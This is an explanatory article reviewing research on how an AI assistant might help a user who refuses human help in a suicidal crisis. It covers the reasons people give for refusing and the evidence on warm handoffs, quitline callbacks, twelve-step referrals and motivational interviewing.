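# How an AI assistant can hand a reluctant user over to human help

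## Why some people refuse human help, and what a handoff is

Many people talk about their mental health with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user mentions suicide, the companies that make these assistants generally want them to suggest human help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a friend. Some users accept the suggestion and others refuse it. There is some evidence from medicine, counselling, crisis lines and software trials on what an assistant should do when a user refuses, though much of it is older than the assistants.

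In an invented example, a man writes to an assistant at one in the morning that he has been thinking about killing himself and has told nobody. The assistant says it is sorry he is in such pain, gives him the number of the national crisis line and urges him to ring it. He writes back, "I'm not calling that." Nobody can tell from this reply whether he fears the police, thinks the line is for other people, rang it last year and had a bad time, or dislikes being told what to do.

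The assistant in this exchange made a *referral*, meaning that it told a person about a source of help and suggested using it. This was a *cold referral*, because the assistant gave him a number and left him to make contact alone. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) uses the same phrase for pointing people to crisis hotlines they were not looking for, and argues that this can be counterproductive, especially when a person cannot afford the service or has had a bad experience with it. In a *warm handoff*, the first helper takes part in making the contact, as when a family doctor walks a patient down the corridor and introduces the counsellor. *Linkage* happens when the person reaches the human helper. A *crisis line* is a phone, text or chat service where trained people answer; the national line in the United States has used the number 988 since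 2022. A *resistant user*, a term that implies no fault, is anyone who may need human help and declines it for whatever reason.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. NPR calculated in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that, with 900 million users, the first rate comes to more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve. The 0.15% also leaves out people who only hint at suicidal plans or intent.

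These figures depend heavily on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% contained some mental health content.

Surveys give much higher numbers because they count anyone who has ever done it and include everyday sadness and stress. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, compared with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, though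 they may have told someone about their distress. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a range of 24% to 47% across general samples of adults.

Two studies suggest that people generally still prefer human help to a chatbot. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) found that 58 people with marked depression or anxiety had weaker intentions to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026) surveyed a commercial panel of adults under 50, and the vast majority would still turn first to family and friends. Users who resist human help are a minority, though perhaps one at higher risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems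 and had used AI for emotional support. For 16.3% of them, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year.

### From distress to care

People drop out at several points on the way from distress to treatment. In *Mental Illness in the Community* (1980), the British researchers David Goldberg and Peter Huxley described five levels, from the whole population to the psychiatric ward, with a filter between each level and the next. The filters are the person's decision to consult a family doctor, the doctor's recognition of the problem, the doctor's decision to refer, and the psychiatrist's decision to admit. Goldberg and Huxley estimated that of every 1,000 people, about 250 had a mental disorder in a given year, about 230 of those saw a family doctor, the doctor recognised the disorder in 140, 17 reached a psychiatrist, and 6 entered hospital.

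Those figures describe Britain in the 1970s, where nearly everyone had a family doctor and saw one in most years. Among suicidal people, the decision to consult filters out far more than 20 in 250. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, cite a cross-national estimate that only about 40% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year had received any mental health treatment that year. An assistant changes this filter more than any of the others, because opening a chat doesn't require making an appointment, sitting in a waiting room or facing another person. Somebody who would never consult a doctor may well describe the same problem to an assistant.

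Recognition can fail even when a person is already in care. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had a therapist, close parents and a close friend. According to NPR, none of them knew how bad things were. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, leaving a record of nearly 1,800 pages. In Goldberg and Huxley's terms, she had consulted a professional, but her therapist never learned what there was to recognise. ChatGPT did recommend 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

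An assistant differs most from a doctor in deciding whom to refer. The family doctors in Goldberg and Huxley's work did not send most patients on to a psychiatrist, whereas an assistant can refer almost everyone because giving out a phone number takes no effort. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% of participants had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support from an AI, and nearly all of those thought an AI should make it. Yet people who received the suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no difference; confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). The comparison cannot show that one kind of referral works better, because participants were recalling twelve months in a single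 survey, and people who have a friend to turn to may also be more likely to receive that suggestion. It does show that one can infer little from a referral about whether the person went on to reach help.

The original model has no separate filter for this loss. A patient who accepts a letter to the psychiatrist but never attends just doesn't appear at the next level. A model for an assistant needs a separate filter between referral and linkage, and the man who writes "I'm not calling that" is at this stage. Others drop out after linkage. Across several settings, the most common number of therapy sessions attended is one.

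Hospital admission is the last stage in the model, and few people reach it, but the prospect of it affects people long before a psychiatrist decides whether to admit them. Someone who expects an honest answer to lead to a locked ward has a reason to tell the doctor nothing or to refuse the phone call.

### What 53 people did after turning to an AI

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of the gap between referral and linkage. In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US non-profit, and collected 53 written accounts of one memorable time the writer had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis. About two thirds had used ChatGPT. For 40%, the trigger was a painful event involving another person, such as a death, an infidelity or a family fight. For 28%, an existing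 condition had got worse, and a quarter felt overwhelmed by life in general. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts.

A third of them chose a machine because they feared that people would judge them, 32% because they had no professional or friend within reach at that moment, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. Sometimes the problem involved the person they would otherwise have confided in. One respondent had no support besides a boyfriend, and things had gone wrong with him.

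Sixty per cent of respondents next took a step that the researchers count as helpful, based on evidence from crisis care between humans: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep. One person described the AI as a bridge through the night until they could ring their regular therapist in the morning. But none of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had kept recommending it. One of them, R52, grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed. More than half the sample had never tried a helpline, and only three people said they would often or always be likely to use one.

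The result of zero out of 53 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The respondents were volunteers from a mental health charity's audience, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, so people whose conversations ended badly may be missing. The researchers saw no transcripts. Only four respondents were actively suicidal, so most perhaps didn't need a crisis line, and those who went to a therapist or a friend had still reached a human. The result is evidence against treating a helpline number as an all-purpose answer to distress, but much weaker evidence about what suicidal people do with one.

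Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest mostly advocates for particular communities. They interpreted both sets of material using the stages of change, a model from health psychology in which a person first contemplates a change, then prepares for it, then acts. They argue that someone who opens a chat in a crisis is already contemplating help, but that giving them a helpline number skips preparation and goes straight to action. The experts suggested small steps to prepare the user, such as asking whether there is a person or place they could go to tomorrow, going through the people in their life to see who might be supportive, and practising the conversation. One advocate recalled designing an online quiz for people who were not ready to get tested for sexually transmitted infections, in which each question also taught them something about testing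 and led them towards a clinic. The researchers conclude that a responsible response makes the user more prepared to take a positive step while calming any intention to do harm. The proposal is reasonable, but it is based on interviews and recollections, and they did not test it.

### Kinds of refusal

"Not ready" still covers many different reasons for refusing help, and a reply that suits one reason can be useless or harmful when the reason is another. The reasons below overlap, and most people who refuse probably have more than one.

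R52's irritation looks like *reactance*, the urge to restore one's freedom by refusing when one feels pushed, though R52 may just have found the advice irrelevant. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of reactance in 1966. It begins when a person believes that a choice is theirs, here whether to speak to anyone, and somebody threatens that freedom by ordering, insisting or removing the alternatives. The person then wants to win the freedom back, and wants it more the more they value the freedom and the heavier the pressure. They may flatly refuse, start to like the forbidden option, or get angry at whoever is pushing. If the theory is right, an assistant that gives a helpline number for the fifth time may leave a person less willing to call than they were after the first. Nobody seems to have counted how often reactance is the real reason for refusing a crisis referral. Surveys of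 people's reasons are badly suited to finding out, because a person in this state will more readily say that the helpline is useless than that they resent being told to ring it.

*Ambivalence* is wanting two things at once. One clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people are often "simultaneously contemplating suicide while contemplating getting help". Someone in this state who refuses help is expressing only one of those wishes and is still undecided. The refusal can also go out of date quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation. A survey that asks once records only the wish that is stronger at that moment, which is one reason to distrust any percentage for ambivalence.

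Other people refuse because they have had dismissive care, police at the door, or a hospital stay they did not agree to. This *learned distrust* is common even among people who use crisis services. In a study of crisis line callers by Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2012), which Jaroszewski and colleagues cite, about 40% of those with suicidal thoughts named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to care. The share could be higher among people who refuse to call, since the study included only people who had called and spoken to a human counsellor. In their sample of AI users, Varadarajan and colleagues found that 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, and only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their main reason for choosing AI. These figures are lower, but the two studies' questions differ too much to compare them directly, and neither question separates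 fear based on experience from fear based on hearsay. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that some avoid helplines because a call might lead to an involuntary hold, and that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

*Help-negation* is the tendency of suicidal people to refuse or avoid available help. Frank Deane, Coralie Wilson and Joseph Ciarrochi (2001) found that university students with stronger suicidal thoughts had weaker intentions to seek help, and that hopelessness did not fully account for this. Their questions concerned human sources of help and predate chatbots by two decades, but the new survey by Varadarajan and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Participants ranked six replies that an AI might give to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Three kept the conversation going, and three offered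 crisis resources or a human. The researchers then scored how far each participant favoured resources or a human over more conversation, with zero meaning no preference. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

So the preference for a handoff had nearly disappeared among the people for whom clinicians would most want one. Their score near zero means that they liked both kinds of reply about equally, not that they were generally averse to handoffs. The slope does not show the cause. People with several risk markers have also had more psychiatric care, and some of what looks like help-negation may be learned distrust. Help-negation only describes a pattern, so an assistant that applies the term to a user still does not know why that user is refusing.

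The reason AI users give most often is that they feel like a burden to other people. Of the 202 participants, 62.4% said they turned to AI to avoid burdening or worrying someone, and 53.0% feared being judged or misunderstood. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so a lack of company was not the main reason. One participant said that turning to people would mean having to be useful to them in return for emotional support. The researchers concede that the feeling of being a burden may lead the other reasons partly because the questionnaire had more items about relationships than about access. Still, most of the participants were in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so these were largely people who had a professional to talk to and held something back anyway.

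Some people won't call a friend because they fear being a burden. This fear may be a symptom as well as a reason for refusing help, since the interpersonal theory of suicide holds that believing others would be better off without you is one cause of the wish to die. In ordinary life, the fear is often too pessimistic. Varadarajan and colleagues point to experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them and overestimated the inconvenience. But those experiments did not involve suicidal people or unsafe homes, and an assistant that promises "your sister will be glad you called" is guessing about someone it doesn't know.

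Many people *wish to manage alone*. Ramin Mojtabai and colleagues (2011), as reported by Jaroszewski and colleagues, found that nearly 75% of people who saw that they needed mental health care but did not seek it wanted to handle the problem themselves. That is the highest figure for any kind of refusal here, and it comes from people with all sorts of mental health problems, only some of whom were suicidal. Similarly, 27.7% of the AI users judged that their trouble did not merit a professional. They may be right, and for a bad week at work they probably are. But people at real risk also play down how ill they are. An assistant cannot know that someone is wrong about their own danger, and if it tells them they are, it will sound as if it has not listened.

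Refusal based on a *wrong belief about the service* is the easiest kind to address, at least in theory. People think that a crisis line is only for someone about to act, or that every call brings the police. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that some do not know crisis lines exist. On Koko, a peer-support app, the barriers that users in crisis picked most often were that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were "too intense". A sentence or two can change a wrong belief, unlike learned distrust, but they need to be true. Crisis lines do occasionally send emergency services without consent. If someone is told that this never happens and then finds out that it does, their mistaken belief becomes a grievance.

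*Cost and lack of access* keep people from care more than from crisis lines. Of the AI users, 30.7% could not afford professional help and 29.2% could not get it soon enough, but when they had to name their single most important reason, 18.8% named a barrier of this sort and 49.0% named an interpersonal one. Since 988 is free and open all night, cost cannot be why an American refuses to call it, though it may well be why the same person ignores "consider speaking to a therapist". Lack of privacy, as in a shared room with thin walls, is also an access problem.

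Finally, some people refuse help because *they cannot see that they are ill*. In psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, a person may not recognize their illness. Psychiatrists call this poor insight, and it is commonly estimated to affect half or more of patients with schizophrenia. These people aren't ambivalent about treatment, because they see no illness to treat. They believe the danger is outside them, so a referral to a psychiatrist seems like a misunderstanding or even part of a plot against them. They may badly want help, but of a different kind. In a sample conversation that OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for a way to make it stop. Surveys of why people refuse help are almost bound to miss this reason, because people who don't know they are ill can't report it.

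### What would have to change

The table pairs each kind of refusal with the change that would make human help acceptable. The remarks in the middle column are invented. The changes in the right-hand column are inferred from the reasons for refusing, and researchers have tried only some of them.

| Kind of refusal | How it may sound | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | "Stop telling me to call." | The pressure stops, and the choice is plainly the person's own |
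| Ambivalence | "Maybe. I don't know." | The person's own reasons for contact outweigh the others for long enough to act |
| Learned distrust | "Last time they sent the police." | A route that does not repeat the bad experience, such as a different service or a helper the person already trusts |
| Help-negation | "Nobody can do anything." | Distress falls somewhat first, or the contact asks for very little effort and no hope |
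| Feeling of being a burden | "They have enough to deal with." | A particular person shows that they want to know, or the helper is someone whose job it is |
| Wish to manage alone | "I'll sort it out myself." | Help that leaves the person in charge, or a point they have chosen at which they would call someone |
| Wrong belief about the service | "That's for people about to do it." | An accurate account of what happens on a call |
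| Cost or lack of access | "I can't afford a therapist." | A free service, a sooner appointment, a private place to talk or type |
| Illness that hides itself | "I'm not ill. They're watching me." | Help with something the person does recognise, such as fear or lack of sleep, often through a relative |

A person's reason for refusing help can fit more than one category. A participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues looks after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and was afraid to tell a professional about their own distress, because if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would be there to watch him. An assistant might respond to this fear of hospitalisation by explaining that most calls to a crisis line end without anyone coming to the door. The carer could believe this and still refuse, because even a small chance of admission is a chance of leaving the husband alone in the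 house. The carer therefore also has a problem of access, in this case to care for the husband, and somebody has to ask who could stay with him for a night.

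## Warm handoffs in medicine: what is transferred and whether it raises attendance

Most research on warm handoffs comes from family practices that employ a therapist on site, where the usual alternative is for the front desk to book an appointment. Some comes from smoking and addiction services. The helpers in all of these studies were human, though in some studies software passed on the patient's name and telephone number. None of the studies tested a language model or dealt specifically with people in a suicidal crisis who were refusing help.

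### The parts of a warm handoff

*Developing an innovative pediatric integrated mental health care program* (Schweitzer, Bird and colleagues, 2023) describes the handoff routine at a group of children's clinics in southern California. The doctor, the family and the therapist meet in the examination room and go over the relevant history together, so that the family can correct anything the doctor gets wrong. The doctor tells the family what seems to be wrong and that the therapist may be able to help, and may then leave. The therapist asks further questions, checks on the child's safety if necessary, agrees a first plan with the family and books the next visit.

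A warm handoff gives the family several things that a cold referral does not. They meet the therapist, and a doctor they already know vouches for that person. The therapist hears their story, so they don't have to tell it again from the beginning. First contact comes within minutes instead of weeks. The therapist also books the appointment, which the family would otherwise have to arrange.

According to *Designing health information technology tools for behavioural health clinicians*, doctors in American practices explained the case aloud during a warm handoff. When they made an ordinary referral through the electronic record, they did not always enter a reason, and the therapist had to search the chart for one.

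Which part of a warm handoff matters most probably depends on why the person is refusing. But nearly all the studies compare the whole handoff with an ordinary referral, so they provide little evidence about the effect of each part.

### Attendance in clinics with a therapist on site

The largest of the clinic studies, *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues, 2018), found no difference in attendance. It used the records of 2,690 adults with a first therapy appointment at Boston Medical Center, which serves mainly low-income and minority patients. Doctors had referred 21% of them by warm handoff. Of all the patients, 40% attended, compared with 41% of those with a handoff. After adjustment for age, insurance, diagnosis, waiting time and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.18).

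Smaller studies found large differences. Taule-Nadal, in *The value of warm handoffs*, reviewed the charts of 197 patients at an urban practice and found that 45% attended after a warm handoff, compared with 24% after a standard referral. Tobin, DePascale and colleagues (2025), in *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care*, studied a shorter version for patients who cannot stay for an extra consultation, in which a member of the psychology team meets the patient briefly and books a later appointment. Of 171 referred patients, 38.6% had this introduction, and 80.3% of those completed a visit, compared with 57.1% of the others. The researchers used a statistical test for matched pairs, although the patients were not matched. An ordinary comparison of the two groups also makes chance an unlikely explanation.

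Studies of children mostly point the same way. Schweitzer and colleagues cite one in which attendance at first appointments rose from 51% to 78% with warm handoffs. Children Now (2025), an American advocacy group, cites a 7.5-fold rise in completed visits among children who screened positive for adverse experiences when a social worker took part in the handoff. *Correlation of warm handoffs versus electronic referrals and engagement with mental health* (Anand and Desai, 2023) compared the two routes to services within a single paediatric clinic. Sharing a building removes some differences between the groups, but doctors still chose whom to introduce, so the comparison is correlational.

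That choice could produce either result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of willing patients and 20% of reluctant ones attend after an ordinary referral, and that a handoff raises both rates by ten percentage points. If doctors save handoffs for the patients they worry about, reluctant patients might make up 80% of the handoff group but only 20% of the rest. Then 38% of the handoff group and 52% of the others will attend, so handoffs look harmful even though they help. If the proportions are reversed, because willing patients are the ones who agree to wait while someone fetches the therapist, the figures become 62% and 28%, and the ten-point benefit looks like 34 points.

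Pace and colleagues suspect that something like the first case happened in Boston, where doctors may have saved handoffs for patients who seemed unlikely to come back. They add that therapists in a busy clinic may not have had time for a proper conversation, so some handoffs recorded as warm may not have included one. Taule-Nadal's data may have the opposite bias, because patients who lived within 20 miles of the clinic appeared most likely to get a handoff and also had a shorter journey to the appointment.

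None of this evidence covers patients who turn down the handoff itself. Lambeck (2019) acknowledges in *Warm Handoff*, a student project at the University of California, San Diego, that the clinics did not record how often patients refused. These patients are the clinics' closest match to the man who writes "I'm not calling that", but the records don't distinguish them from patients who were never offered an introduction.

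Random assignment would remove the problem of selection. Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2023) used it in *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, but with an imaginary referral. They asked 560 Canadian students to picture themselves in a video appointment with their doctor. Each student then watched one of three clips, in which the doctor either introduced a mental health professional during the call, booked a later appointment with the same professional, or referred the patient to an outside service. Students who saw the introduction were more likely than those who saw the outside referral to say they would accept (odds ratio 1.42) and would continue with treatment (1.87).

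This is a surrogate outcome, since nobody had an appointment to attend. The researchers also compared each of the other two clips with the outside referral but not with each other, so the results don't separate the effect of the introduction from the convenience of having a professional at the doctor's own practice. The booked appointment also raised the intention to continue, by a smaller amount (1.34). 79% of the students said they would accept what their clip offered, which makes them a poor guide to people who refuse. Still, the study suggests that an introduction can have some appeal when everyone is on a screen.

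### Waiting time

In Boston, the wait predicted attendance far better than the handoff did. Patients attended 82% of appointments set for the day of the referral, 40% of those within the next 30 days and 29% of those later still. The same-day figure is somewhat weaker evidence about waiting, because those patients were already at the hospital and did not have to decide again or make another trip. In at least 39 cases, the therapist turned the handoff into the first appointment. This suggests that fewer people drop out between referral and first appointment when both happen in one visit.

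Lambeck's results are similar. Among 945 referrals at three San Diego clinics, 119 of them with a warm handoff, only the delay before the appointment predicted whether the patient attended. The handoff made no difference once the analysis took the delay into account. But patients with a handoff also had shorter delays. If a handoff works by getting people seen sooner, holding the delay constant removes that benefit from the results. Lambeck therefore describes the effect as indirect. This can't explain the lack of effect in Boston, where the odds ratio was 1.02 before any adjustment.

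Long waits and distress may compound each other. *Getting them through the door* (2025), a review of research on training for parents of children with disruptive behaviour, reports that families are less likely to attend a first appointment the longer they wait and the more distressed they are. Some families said the problem had eased by the time their turn came, so not every missed appointment is a failure. But a suicidal person who feels better after three weeks may still need help the next time.

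*Evaluation of a brief intervention within a stepped care whole of service model for personality disorder* describes a clinic that received nearly all its patients from a team that treats people in crisis. The clinic offered 80% of them an appointment within seven days, with a median of three, and 84% of the 191 people referred attended at least one session. That is more than double the Boston rate, in a group that many clinicians would expect to be hard to engage. However, the study had no comparison group, and the crisis team may have referred mainly people who had already agreed to go.

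### Connecting smokers to a quitline

Better evidence comes from quitlines, telephone counselling services for people who want to stop smoking. In *Ask-Advise-Connect*, Vidrine, Shete and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned ten family practices in Houston to one of two ways to refer smokers. Staff at all ten asked patients whether they smoked and briefly advised smokers to quit. At five practices, they then offered smokers a card with the quitline's number and encouraged them to ring. At the other five, they asked whether the quitline could ring the patient. If the patient agreed, the electronic record system sent their name and number to the quitline, and a counsellor rang within 48 hours. At the card practices, 0.6% of all identified smokers enrolled in treatment, compared with 7.8% at the callback practices.

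The same team repeated the trial at ten clinics for low-income patients and found a bigger difference. Vidrine, Shete and colleagues report in *Efficacy of Ask Advise Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System* that 0.5% of smokers enrolled after getting the card, compared with 14.7% when the quitline called them. Staff at the two sets of clinics may not have recorded smokers equally thoroughly, but that could hardly explain a nearly thirtyfold difference.

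These trials are useful here because they contained so little of a warm handoff. Nobody introduced the smoker to a counsellor by name, and the system passed on the smoker's phone number but not their history. The main change was that the quitline called the smoker within two days, instead of the smoker having to call. The smoker also had an easier question to answer, "may they ring you?" instead of "will you ring them?" So having the service take the next step can have a large effect without the other parts of a warm handoff. Still, more than three quarters of the smokers at the callback clinics never spoke to the quitline.

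In the second trial, only 56 of the 10,722 smokers at the card clinics ever spoke to the quitline, but 95% of those 56 enrolled. At the callback clinics, 1,707 of the 7,237 smokers spoke to it, and 62% of those enrolled. Counting only the people who got through would make the card look better, even though a much smaller share of all its smokers enrolled. The researchers had predicted this in the trial's ISRCTN register entry, reasoning that smokers who call on their own are more motivated. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged its referrals only by how well people did after reaching a crisis line.

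Studies of referrals to social services show similar gaps. The systematic review *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* includes one study in which 41% of children reached an educational service when staff made the referral directly, compared with 18% when staff left the contact to the family. In another, the share of patients who reached the service rose from 5% to 75% after staff switched to direct referral, though before-and-after comparisons are more prone to bias than randomised trials.

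### Enrolment and benefit

Reaching a service does not guarantee that it helps. Piñeiro, Vidrine and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of Ask-Advise-Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System*, followed the callback system for 34 months at 13 clinics, where 11.8% of more than 40,000 smokers enrolled. Six months later, 16.6% reported abstinence, but biochemical tests confirmed it in only 4.5%. People asked whether the help worked may report better results than a test would show, and there is no equivalent test for suicidal distress.

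A trial at two large hospitals in Kansas showed even more clearly that higher enrolment does not always bring more benefit. *Using "warm handoffs" to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge*, its published protocol, describes a real warm handoff, in which a member of staff rang the quitline from the bedside, told the counsellor that a patient was coming on the line and handed over the phone. For the comparison group, staff faxed a referral and the quitline tried to reach the patient after discharge. Enrolment was 99.6% with the handoff and 59.6% with the fax. Six months later, tests confirmed that 25.4% of the handoff group and 25.3% of the fax group had stopped smoking.

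One explanation is that the extra people who enrolled because of the handoff gained little from the quitline. Another is that the fax group had more help before leaving hospital. The protocol gave them about 20 minutes with the hospital's own counsellor, while patients in the handoff group had about five minutes before the call and then about 20 with the quitline. If so, the handoff mostly replaced the hospital's counselling with the quitline's. It also cost the hospital less per patient. All 1,054 patients already wanted to stay off cigarettes, so the trial shows what a handoff does for willing people, and its near-perfect enrolment is a poor guide to how many others would enrol.

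A handoff can make help less effective if the new service offers less than the person could get by staying. Sherman, Link and colleagues (2016), in *Smoking-cessation interventions for urban hospital patients*, randomly assigned smokers to intensive counselling or a referral to the state quitline. After six months, 37.4% of the counselled group were abstinent, compared with 31.5% of those referred. An assistant's makers therefore can't assume that a transfer will help. The result does not mean that a chatbot should keep suicidal users instead of transferring them, because the trial's counsellors were trained people and a crisis line can do things that an assistant cannot.

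### Introducing patients to self-help groups

Attending Alcoholics Anonymous or a similar twelve-step group means walking into a room of strangers, so these groups are a fair test of whether a personal introduction helps. In an early experiment, therapists had some patients speak by phone with a current group member during the session and arrange to go to a particular meeting. *The Role of Mutual-Help Groups in Extending the Framework of Treatment*, a review, reports that all of these patients attended at least one meeting in the following month, while none of those given only information and encouragement did. Humphreys (2001), in *Can encouraging substance abuse patients to participate in self-help groups reduce demand*, confirms that the researchers assigned patients at random. Even so, a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller difference.

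Timko, DeBenedetti and Billow ran a larger trial with 345 outpatients starting treatment for addiction, reported in *Intensive referral to 12-Step self-help groups* (2006). The standard referral was a timetable of local meetings and some encouragement. In the intensive version, counsellors put the patient in touch with a volunteer from a group, talked through any worries about attending, and used a journal to check whether the patient had gone. According to the review, attendance over the first six months was about equal, but the intensive group was more involved in the meetings they went to. In the trial's one-year report, *A randomized controlled trial of intensive referral to 12-step self-help groups* (2007), the intensive group had higher attendance and involvement in each half of the year.

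Intensive referral also showed signs of benefit beyond attendance. Friedmann, in *Intensive Referral to 12-Step Groups Improves Outcomes*, reports that 78% of the intensive group were abstinent from drugs at six months, compared with 70% of the standard group. For alcohol, the figures were 76% and 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients reported all of this themselves. Almost all of them had been in treatment before, so most probably knew what a meeting was like. The counsellor therefore had less to explain than an assistant would with someone who has never rung a crisis line.

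In a later trial by Timko's team, the volunteer joined the counselling session. The patients had both an addiction and a psychiatric illness, and the meetings were for people with both. The volunteer, who had been through the same thing, told the patient a little of their own history and arranged to go to a meeting together. According to *Lived Experience in New Models of Care for Substance Use Disorder*, 23% of these patients went to at least one such meeting within six months, compared with 13% after a standard referral. They also used drugs less and had fewer psychiatric symptoms, though they drank no less.

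### What software can take over

Passing on the user's story is the part of a warm handoff that suits software best. No counsellor could read a record as long as Sophie Rottenberg's during a call. An assistant could reduce a long conversation to a few sentences and let the user correct them, much as the family in the examination room can correct the doctor. The user could then paste the text into a crisis chat, read it out on the phone or show it to a therapist the next morning. The user has to decide whether to send it, since they may have chosen a machine so that nobody would know. Researchers haven't tested whether sparing people the retelling raises attendance by itself, and a crisis counsellor will probably ask some of the questions again.

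Software can also take over some of the next step, which is the part of a handoff with the strongest randomised evidence. An assistant can write the first text message or open the chat page, so that the user only has to press send. To follow the Houston trials more closely, the assistant would ask whether a counsellor may contact the user, and a counsellor would then do so. This needs a service that has agreed to make such calls, and products that notify or connect a person depend on similar arrangements. Unlike the smokers in those trials, a user may fear that the police will come, and may find giving the phone number needed for a callback more frightening than ringing anonymously.

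Vouching is hard for an AI assistant to reproduce. A doctor who says "I've worked with her for years" is using the patient's trust in the doctor to recommend the therapist. An assistant has never worked with the counsellor who will answer tonight, and claiming otherwise would be lying to someone who may already distrust services. It can accurately describe what usually happens on a call, and it can ask whether the user knows anyone who has used the service, because that person can vouch for it honestly. People who confide in an assistant seem to trust it in some way, but none of these studies shows whether that trust would extend to a stranger it recommends.

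An assistant can take waiting times into account when it suggests a service. Referring someone in crisis to a therapist with a three-week wait risks the losses that Pace and colleagues found, so the assistant should first suggest a service that answers tonight, with the therapist as a later step. It can also keep the user company while they wait for a counsellor to pick up, and check on them the next day. The evidence for checking the next day comes mainly from follow-up calls after a crisis.

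A personal introduction requires another person who is free at that moment, which even hospitals and clinics struggle to provide. At the San Diego clinics in Lambeck's study, a therapist was available for handoffs about 70% of the time. A doctor interviewed for *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment for posttraumatic stress disorder in primary care* said that each handoff required a room and an extra 10 to 15 minutes. In *Integrating Primary Care Into Community Mental Health Centres in Texas, USA*, an administrator recalled telling staff who were escorting patients to another department, "You can't leave. If nobody's there, you wait until somebody shows up." An AI assistant can wait indefinitely, but a user writing at one in the morning may not. If a reluctant user finally agrees to an introduction and nobody comes, they have one more reason to refuse the next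 time.

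## Motivational interviewing with people who do not want help

A warm handoff only helps a person who agrees to it. *Motivational interviewing* is a way of talking with people who have not agreed to accept help. The counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 as a treatment for problem drinkers, at a time when addiction counsellors usually confronted their clients.

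*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) traces the method to an unexpected result. Miller had trained nine counsellors to deliver behaviour therapy for drinking, and three supervisors ranked them by how well they showed that they understood their clients. That ranking accounted for about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, far more than the differences between the therapies in the trial. The sample was small, but other researchers found similar effects. Miller then spent a sabbatical in Norway, where a group of young psychologists kept interrupting his role-plays to ask why he had said what he did, and the method began as his answers to them.

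### The method step by step

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* describes Aimi, a language model that uses motivational interviewing, and sets out the method's four stages. In *engaging*, the counsellor builds trust, mostly by listening. In *focusing*, the counsellor and the person agree on which change to discuss. In *evoking*, the counsellor asks about the person's own reasons for that change and encourages them to say more. In *planning*, which starts once the person seems motivated enough, they turn those reasons into a concrete step.

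Focusing on a particular change matters with a suicidal person. The man who writes "I'm not calling that" could be talking about staying alive tonight, telling one person, or ringing a crisis line. *Change talk* is what a person says in favour of a change, and *sustain talk* is what they say in favour of staying as they are, so the same sentence can be either, depending on the goal. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, point out that pouring out one's despair is sustain talk if the goal is to refrain from suicide. If the goal is to seek help, talking about one's problems might be change talk.

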